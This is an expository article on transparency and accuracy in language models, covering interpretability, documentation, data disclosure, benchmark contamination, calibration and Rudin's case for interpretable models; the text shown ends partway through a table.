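# Transparency and accuracy as design goals for language models

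## How language models work and what can be hidden about them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; software picks one, appends it and runs the program again. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. People who build or buy one usually want it to be accurate, meaning that its outputs match the right answer often, or closely, on cases absent from its training. Many also want it to be transparent, which can mean that people can follow the model's computation, read the reasoning it writes down, look up how its developer built and tested it, or find out what text it learned from. Engineers and philosophers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, a developer should give up for these kinds of transparency.

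### From text to parameters and back

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them using its many parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence presented six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The smallest has about one billion parameters and the largest about 379 billion, with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

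Most current language models share a design, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of neural networks, describe its computation as a running total. Each token starts as a list of numbers (6,144 of them in the largest K2-Horizon model), and every layer of the model adds two corrections to that list. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, which is how a dose in one sentence can attach to a drug in the sentence before. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the list at each position on its own. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

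$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the set of lists as it arrives from the layer below. After the last layer (the 61st, in that K2-Horizon model) one more multiplication turns the list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

Training finds parameters that let a model predict text well. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss measures how far the prediction fell short, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The K2 Team ran this procedure over 15.1 trillion tokens for its largest model. Barez and colleagues note that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Nobody enters a rule of grammar or a safe dose of insulin. If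 the model ends up with something that works like such a rule, that came from training it to predict text.

Later stages turn a predictor of web text into something people can use. The K2 Team followed pre-training with a stage it calls mid-training, which used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material (long documents, code, worked reasoning). Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes an added step between these two that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The team also trained one version, Olmo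 3 Think, to write out intermediate steps before it answers, text that researchers call a chain of thought.

Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced five small models in November 2026, reports results on a suite covering multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. The largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on it. Such scores measure only outputs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a robust method and the other on a brittle shortcut.

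*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a well-known case from medicine in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital data, where asthmatic patients died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. More test cases from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, since the model predicted their outcomes correctly.

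### Why access to every number is not understanding

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record every number in the computation above, yet philosophers and engineers routinely call these systems opaque. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives two reasons. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and the individual operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning they do not stand for anything a person could name.

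The largest K2-Horizon model activates about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and each of those takes part in roughly one multiplication. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 750 years to produce a single token and more than 200,000 years to produce a 300-token summary, not counting the work of reading the document. A computer does this arithmetic in seconds, but it produces the same unreadable list.

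Language models are hard to understand because of their size, and also because their individual parts often have no clear meaning. In a small decision tree, to use Lipton's example, one node might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a doctor can agree or disagree with it. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it were large whenever the word "blue" appeared, stayed near zero otherwise, and pushed the output towards blue things when a researcher increased it. Some neurons behave roughly like this, but many respond strongly to several concepts that have no visible connection, which researchers call polysemanticity.

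One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when concepts do not outnumber neurons. Whatever the cause, reading a model neuron by neuron does not work. Researchers have used better units of analysis to explain parts of what some models do, but no one can yet fully explain a large model. A model is opaque when people can record its entire computation but cannot understand it.

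### Four questions about one summary

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to condense long patient records into a paragraph for the ward doctor, and one summary leaves out a blood thinner. The hospital wants to know what went wrong.

If a language model leaves a drug out of its summary of a medical record, people could ask how its computation produced that omission. This is a question about interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. They could also ask what reasoning the model wrote down. If there is a chain of thought, a doctor can look for the line where the drug disappears, but may not find one. Other questions concern how the developer built and tested the model, including whether anybody tried it on medical records, how often it dropped a drug, and which uses the developer advised against. The published or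 filed records that answer these questions are the model's documentation. People could also ask what the model learned from, for instance whether the training text included clinical notes, in what languages and from which years. Answering that requires data disclosure, which means information about the training data or access to the data itself.

Information about one aspect of a language model often doesn't answer questions about the others. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as open-weight, which means that their parameters are available for download, whether or not the training data is public. OpenAI also promises users the full chain of thought, and reports that the larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. It discloses much less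 about the training data, which it describes as a text-only set of "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science and engineering, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content and ending in June 2024. A hospital could run the larger model on its own machine, store every intermediate number and read all of the reasoning, and still have no way to learn whether the training data included discharge letters.

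K2-Horizon is close to the reverse, a fully open model released with its parameters, training data and training code. The K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved versions of the models from successive points in training, and the logs of 58 training runs. The hospital could search the pre-training text for the name of the missing drug, and read how the team built each part of the corpus and what the team tested. But the model that dropped the drug is still a transformer with 379 billion parameters, and publishing its history does not make any of its neurons readable. Researchers still have to work out how the model functions, though disclosure on this scale gives them material to study. Ai2 released 1,707 saved versions of its Olmicro models partly so that others could investigate when particular abilities emerge.

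Whether a model writes out its reasoning is also separate from how openly it is documented. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct on the same openly documented base models. Think writes out its steps, while Instruct answers directly because its developers wanted shorter, faster replies. A hospital that chose Instruct would have access to the training data but no written reasoning.

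Developers of language models described as "open" often leave out information about how the models were trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how a developer pre-trained a model. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 that also gave substantial access to training data and code met 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that their method produces some of this gap, since access to data and code both defined the groups and earned points. More surprisingly, none of the 14 met the criterion for reporting which languages the data contained, even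 though their developers gave substantial access to the data itself.

Companies differ in transparency as much as releases do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose. Among those with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A closed model can even be better documented than an open one on a single point. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used models to simulate survey answers, compared Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash with LG's open-weight K-EXAONE. Google documents its model's knowledge cutoff date, but LG does not document K-EXAONE's.

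### A mechanism people can follow, or an explanation after the fact

The doctor on the ward probably wants a reason rather than 23.6 billion multiplications. Lipton's paper, still the standard reference on this difference, separates two things that people had been calling interpretability.

One is a transparent mechanism, which lets people understand how the model works. Lipton allows for degrees of it. The strictest standard is that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A weaker one is that each part has an intuitive meaning. The weakest is that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Large language models do badly on all three. Stepping through the calculation would take a person 750 years per token, polysemantic neurons have no single intuitive meaning,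 and Lipton notes that modern deep learning comes with no such proofs. He also warns that older methods aren't necessarily transparent, since a decision tree with enough branches, or a linear formula with thousands of inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Lipton associates this approach with the question "what else can the model tell me?" For example, a system that classifies tumours might justify the verdict "malignant" by displaying the past tumours it treats as most similar. This approach leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but the explanation may be wrong about the model. Lipton describes a project in which one program learned to choose actions and a second learned to describe the first program's strategy in words, using explanations from human players.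 The second program was trained to sound like those players, and nothing in the set-up tied its sentences to how the first program chose its actions.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. If the summariser dropped the blood thinner because the drug appeared only on the last page of the record, then "it was on the last page" is faithful and "it was no longer clinically relevant" is not, even if it sounds sensible to a doctor. Readers can easily judge whether an explanation is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires independent evidence about the computation, and they wanted an explanation because they lacked that evidence.

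A chain of thought fits awkwardly into Lipton's scheme. The model writes it before the answer, and later tokens depend on it, so it can be part of the mechanism that produces the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But the same opaque computation produces the chain of thought, and training on next-token prediction does not guarantee that the written steps are the ones that determined the answer.

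### What there is to pay for

These kinds of openness pose different risks to accuracy. Better documentation, a published corpus and post-hoc explanations do not change the model's parameters. However, a developer who may train only on text it can publish has less text to choose from. Requiring the computation to be made of parts that people can read restricts which models training can produce.

Researchers disagree about whether that restriction reduces accuracy. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define a trade-off as a hard choice between two goods that cannot both be had in full, and argue that the choice between accuracy and interpretability often isn't one. Buijsman reviews the experiments and finds no clear rule that more explainable systems are less accurate.

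When transparency does reduce accuracy, people disagree about values as well as engineering. Buijsman describes one camp that accepts opaque systems even in high-risk settings if they are reliable enough, and another that thinks people are owed explanations of decisions about them even when the opaque system is right more often. A hospital, for example, may have to choose between a summariser that omits fewer drugs but whose omissions nobody can explain and one that omits more but lets the staff see why. Which of the four forms of transparency (a readable computation, written reasoning, documentation or disclosed data) is worth any loss of accuracy, and in which uses?

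## What accuracy means and what must be disclosed to measure it

To know how much transparency reduces accuracy, we first have to measure accuracy. This is simple for a classifier, a program that puts each case into one of a few categories. If a program that reads chest X-rays labels 870 of 1,000 new images correctly, its accuracy is 87%. The images have to be new because a program could get 100% on its training images by storing the answers. Even with new images, the figure can mislead. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate even though it never detects the disease.

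Language models are harder to score because a medical record has many acceptable summaries and a sentence can continue in many ways. Researchers therefore use several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Loss, scores, confidence and use

Loss measures prediction directly. The tester takes a text, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms. Perplexity is the same quantity on a more intuitive scale. For a text of T tokens,

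$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a drug's name probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

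A model can reach a lower loss without getting more answers right. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss on those problems than the researchers estimate is possible with clean text, however much computing is used. But models trained on up to ten copies solved hardly any more problems than those trained on none, and scores jumped only at around 100 copies.

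A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which a grader accepts the model's output, so it also depends on the grader. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used grading program accepted only about 70% of MATH's official solutions. They worked with the program's developers to fix it.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

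$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which is 1 divided by the answer's perplexity.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence |
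|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Before post-training, LLaMA-3.1-8B was wrong on nearly half the questions but very well calibrated. The last column makes post-training look worse than it is, because the post-trained models are confident far more often, including when they are right. A user who accepted only answers with at least 95% confidence would accept 6% of the original LLaMA model's answers, 97% of them correct, and 25% of the post-trained model's answers, 89% of them correct. That drop in accuracy is still a real loss for anyone who relies on confidence to decide which answers to check. Earlier studies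 reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that post-training damages calibration.

A hospital needs to know how often a model's summaries of the hospital's own records are right. No public benchmark measures that, but some evidence shows how badly scores can carry over to slightly different work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a comparison in which researchers had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

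### When the test is in the training data

A less innocent explanation for such a drop is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model saw 200 of them in training. It gets 95% of those right and 70% of the other 800. That makes 190 + 560 = 750 correct answers, so the developer reports 75%. On new questions of the same kind the model would get 70%. In general,

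$$\text{reported} - \text{true} = c\,(a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{new}}) = 0.2 \times (0.95 - 0.70) = 0.05$$

where c is the share of questions the model has seen and each a is its accuracy on that group. The obvious remedy is to score only the 800, but this requires knowing which 200 to leave out, and that usually takes a search of the training data. Developers can do it themselves. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact models, compares scores on original and cleaned tests and finds differences within 2.5 points on most benchmarks. Outsiders can repeat such a check only if they have the data.

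Researchers who can't see a model's training data have to look for traces of test questions in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models that have not had post-training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, in this way. Marking every recited question wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two models lost 1.5 and 1.3.

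The correction is harsh because it assumes the model would have failed every question it had seen. In the worked example, it would give 56%, well below the true 70%. But the method also misses any question the model saw but does not recite word for word. The 16.6 points indicate that ERNIE's contamination is heavy, but they don't measure how much it inflated the score.

Researchers can measure how much contamination inflates scores by adding it deliberately. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks in which the right choice among four values depended on a private fact that could not be inferred from the task. He trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Exposure to the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Models without the facts could only guess, scoring about 25%, so these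 figures isolate the effect of exposure but do not transfer directly to a benchmark on which a model already scores 70%. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding three full copies of six ordinary benchmarks to a model's fine-tuning data raised its average score from 42.5 to 53.3.

The worked case also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the 800 unseen questions are unaffected. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They made four reworded versions of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and mixed them into 10,000 training examples, a rate per question that they had estimated from real training data. In all three models they tried, accuracy on 125 *other*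 MuSR questions was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For one model, part of the gap arose because the cleanly trained version got worse. If the effect is general, leaving out the questions a model has seen would not recover its true accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite in their small models, whose gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems. Those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without training on the leaked questions, so they probably had little existing ability for that training to improve.

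Developers filter their training data for test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports the removal of 20,671 post-training samples that matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's mid-training data to remove text that shared runs of words with test questions. But when Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on the reworded duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in Olmo 3's post-training data. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

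They could find these things only because Ai2 publishes its data, and they warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated. A developer that discloses nothing avoids this embarrassment, which gives companies a reason to withhold their data. None of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Because the effects can be as large as ten points, small differences between companies' scores on public benchmarks carry little information.

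### The case against closed models in research

Contamination is only one reason to want disclosure. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour. Most of their argument does not depend on contamination. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, such as ChatGPT in a browser. They assume that researchers want results that hold beyond the session in which they ran the test, and they see three obstacles to getting such results from closed models.

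Companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it, and withdraw old versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, their accuracy at recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 tests because both versions are gone. A product may also add hidden instructions, web search, a calculator or filters to the language model, so a good result in arithmetic may come from the calculator rather than the model. Some measures also require information that the text output doesn't include. Loss and perplexity are calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to a text that the tester chose. Michaelov and colleagues believe no closed model has offered these since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1, though some companies do supply probabilities for text their model produced.

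A user can ask a model how sure it is, but the reply may not match those probabilities. Another workaround is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a measure of disagreement between repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well before post-training but barely better than chance afterwards.

Michaelov and colleagues allow exceptions. One success by a closed model proves that some system can do the task, and a mathematical proof from a closed model is as good as any other if others can check it. They also acknowledge that unknown overlap between training and test data can distort results for open-weight models too.

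### Measuring accuracy with secret questions

Someone who only wants to know how accurate a system is might argue that none of this disclosure is necessary, because they can write new questions, keep them secret, and count the right answers.

At Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested models on the 820 problems in *GIM*. All the problems were private at the time, which rules out direct contamination whatever the training data contained. In one of them, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. New questions also reveal memorisation. For *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on those and 74% on new ones.

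This reply succeeds against much of the case for openness. A hospital buys the whole product, so it does not need to know whether the model or the calculator produced the correct answers. If the product changes, the hospital can run its secret questions again. It can even check stated confidence by counting how often answers marked "90% sure" were right. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate closed systems as complete products if companies kept versions fixed and available. But secret tests cannot show why one system beats another or whether a training method caused the improvement, which is what many scientists want to know.

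Secret tests can also take a lot of expert work. Patel and colleagues needed about 11 hours per problem, some 9,000 hours in all. Sending a question to a closed model also normally shows it to the model's owner. Contracts can forbid the company to train on the question, as they did for GIM, but outsiders cannot easily verify that the company complies. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, piloted a technical solution. They ran the questions through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a chip that encrypts its memory, so that neither side could read the other's material. The guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model.

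Readers who rely on a secret test to judge a model have to trust the test, because they can't inspect its tasks. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, because its tasks are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The company also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from testing many versions privately and publishing the best result, as *LLM Olympiad*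 (2026) points out. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.

How much transparency an accuracy claim needs therefore depends on what it claims. "This product got 84% of these questions right in November" requires documentation of the version, the settings and the number of attempts, and a test that someone independent has inspected, but the developer can keep the parameters and training data secret. The settings need documenting because they can change the score substantially. On GIM, switching off the written reasoning of Google's Gemma 4 31B lowered its score by about a third of the gap between the best and worst entries on the leaderboard. If the developer instead offers a score on a public benchmark as evidence about new questions, the claim also depends on evidence about how much the benchmark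 overlaps with the training data, which requires data disclosure or an audit by someone with access to the data. Neither claim requires interpretability, since people can establish that an opaque model is accurate without understanding how it works.

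## When accuracy and interpretability really conflict

The conventional view is that people have to give up some accuracy to get a model they can understand, because the most accurate models are complicated and complicated models are hard to understand.

### Breiman's two cultures

The classic statement of this view is Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), which divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of statisticians, assume that nature produced the data by some fairly simple formula, estimate the formula's coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman, an algorithmic modeller, complained that data modellers often drew conclusions about their formulas rather than about nature, and rarely checked how well the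 formulas predicted.

He had also helped to invent a method that people can follow. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions about them. When Breiman studied delays in criminal courts, he showed a large tree to a room of Colorado judges. One of its branches split off a district with longer delays, and on his way out he heard a judge say that he had known the people there "were dragging their feet". Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. A random forest, which grows perhaps 100 trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote, got A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. These are some of his error rates on new cases:

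| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

### What counts as a trade-off

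Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a trade-off: no available option satisfies both aims, and the choice is hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect. For example, a government that tests a policy with a randomised trial gets good evidence but withholds the policy from half the participants. If another design gave equally good evidence and left nobody out, the government would face no trade-off.

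Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way, and they doubt one would be easy to produce, because interpretability is so vague. Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proves something close to it by using simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability. In his framework, for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer, though the improvement could be tiny.

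Suppose someone plots every model that people could currently build for a task, with accuracy on the vertical axis and interpretability on the horizontal. Some models are worse than another model on one measure and no better on the other. The rest form the frontier. Moving along the frontier means losing some accuracy to gain interpretability, or the reverse. A model below the frontier is badly built, because its owner could improve it on one measure without making it worse on the other.

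The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin treats the search for frontier models as an optimisation problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, looks for the model f that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number of training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where the size might be the number of rules, and λ is the extra error someone would accept to have one rule fewer. Suppose a list of 3 rules gets 8% of cases wrong and a list of 10 rules gets 7% wrong. With λ = 0.01 the short list is better (0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, against 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17). With λ = 0.001 the long list is slightly better, 0.080 against 0.083. Different values of λ pick out different points on the frontier, at least as measured on the training data.

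Rudin thinks that many supposed trade-offs come from comparing a good opaque model with a readable one that is less accurate than it could be. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but wasn't based on any data. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a tree-building algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. Breiman's table has a version of this problem. He grew his single trees with CART, the 1984 algorithm, which picks questions by rules of thumb and never checks whether the whole tree is the best one available. He then treated CART's accuracy as the limit for any single tree. Rudin replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that modern algorithms can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

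### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Many companies now follow Breiman's advice by deploying an opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation. Rudin opposes this for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation can't always match the model, because then the explanation could replace it. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

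An explanation can also match a model's outputs while calculating them differently. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a formula can use race to approximate a score that doesn't use race as an input.

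Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations that are true but partial. A mechanic can correctly explain why a car stopped without describing the whole engine. Rudin replies that partial explanations often leave out the part that matters. In one of her examples, heat maps show which areas of a dog photograph an image classifier relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither explains why the classifier would choose one label over the other.

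Complicated models are also easy to use incorrectly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If each piece has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error in their file.

Rudin would rather train a model that people can read. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model consisting of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS.

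This famous comparison is weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model, though a more complicated one might have been more accurate. Rudin cites better evidence from studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

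She proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

### Many models that fit equally well

To explain why readable models so often match the accuracy of less readable ones, Rudin starts from an observation of Breiman's. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear formula, and many of the resulting formulas usually come within 1% of the lowest error, even though they use different variables. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. He used it to argue against the data modellers, since formulas that fit equally well can't all describe the mechanism that produced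 the data.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea an exact form. For a family of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat{R}(F,\theta) = \{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

where L̂ is the error on the training data and f̂ is the best model in the family. If the best model gets 7% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that gets at most 8% wrong.

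The argument then depends on noise. In noisy data, cases with the same inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two people of the same age with the same record may behave differently after release. No model can predict such outcomes perfectly, and many models do about equally well, so the Rashomon set is large. Because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, a large set probably contains a simple model.

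A simple model is not guaranteed to exist, and even when one does, finding it can be a very hard computing problem. But Semenova and colleagues offer a way to judge, with little computation, whether the search is worthwhile. If several standard methods get similar scores on a dataset, the set of good models is probably large. On all 52 datasets they examined, allowing more complex models reduced training error at first and then made little difference. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that on 19 datasets, good models made up a larger share of simple model families than of complex ones.

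Suppose a hospital tests a short rule list and a forest on the same 1,000 patients. The list gets 920 right (92%) and the forest 930 (93%). They disagree about 50 patients, and the forest is right about 30 of them. The standard error of the gap is roughly √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from the list being 0.4 points better to the forest being 2.4 points better. The hospital therefore can't tell whether the forest is better. It also can't rule out a two-point gap, in which case the list would make 2,000 more mistakes per 100,000 patients. To reliably detect a true one-point gap at this rate of disagreement, the hospital would need about 4,000 test patients.

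### Comparisons on tabular data

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each case is a row and each column has a meaning, such as age or income. In the detailed results of a large comparison by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp, the best opaque model scored higher than the best readable one on 62 of 90 datasets, or 69%. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* gives a conflicting account of the study, reporting that a readable model could replace an opaque one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of datasets.

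The researchers limited trees, rule lists and linear formulas to seven elements, roughly what a person can keep in mind. They compared these with models that people can't easily follow, namely neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large versions of the readable models. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags. The gap was small on most datasets, but the opaque models were far ahead on a few and the readable models were well ahead on a few others. The opaque models' advantage tended to be greater where a straight line could not separate the classes, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant.

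The study may overstate that advantage a little. It compared the best opaque model with the best interpretable one, each chosen by test score, and there were more opaque models to choose from. It also left out the optimised trees that Rudin recommends. Still, a small average accuracy gap doesn't help someone whose dataset is one of the few with a large gap.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) studied two public decisions: which of 1,044 Portuguese students to tutor because they were likely to fail, and which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, tax assessors should inspect because they were likely to sell for at least $645,000. Tutors and assessors could reach only 25% of cases, so the researchers also measured precision among the 25% that each model ranked highest.

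| Task and measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
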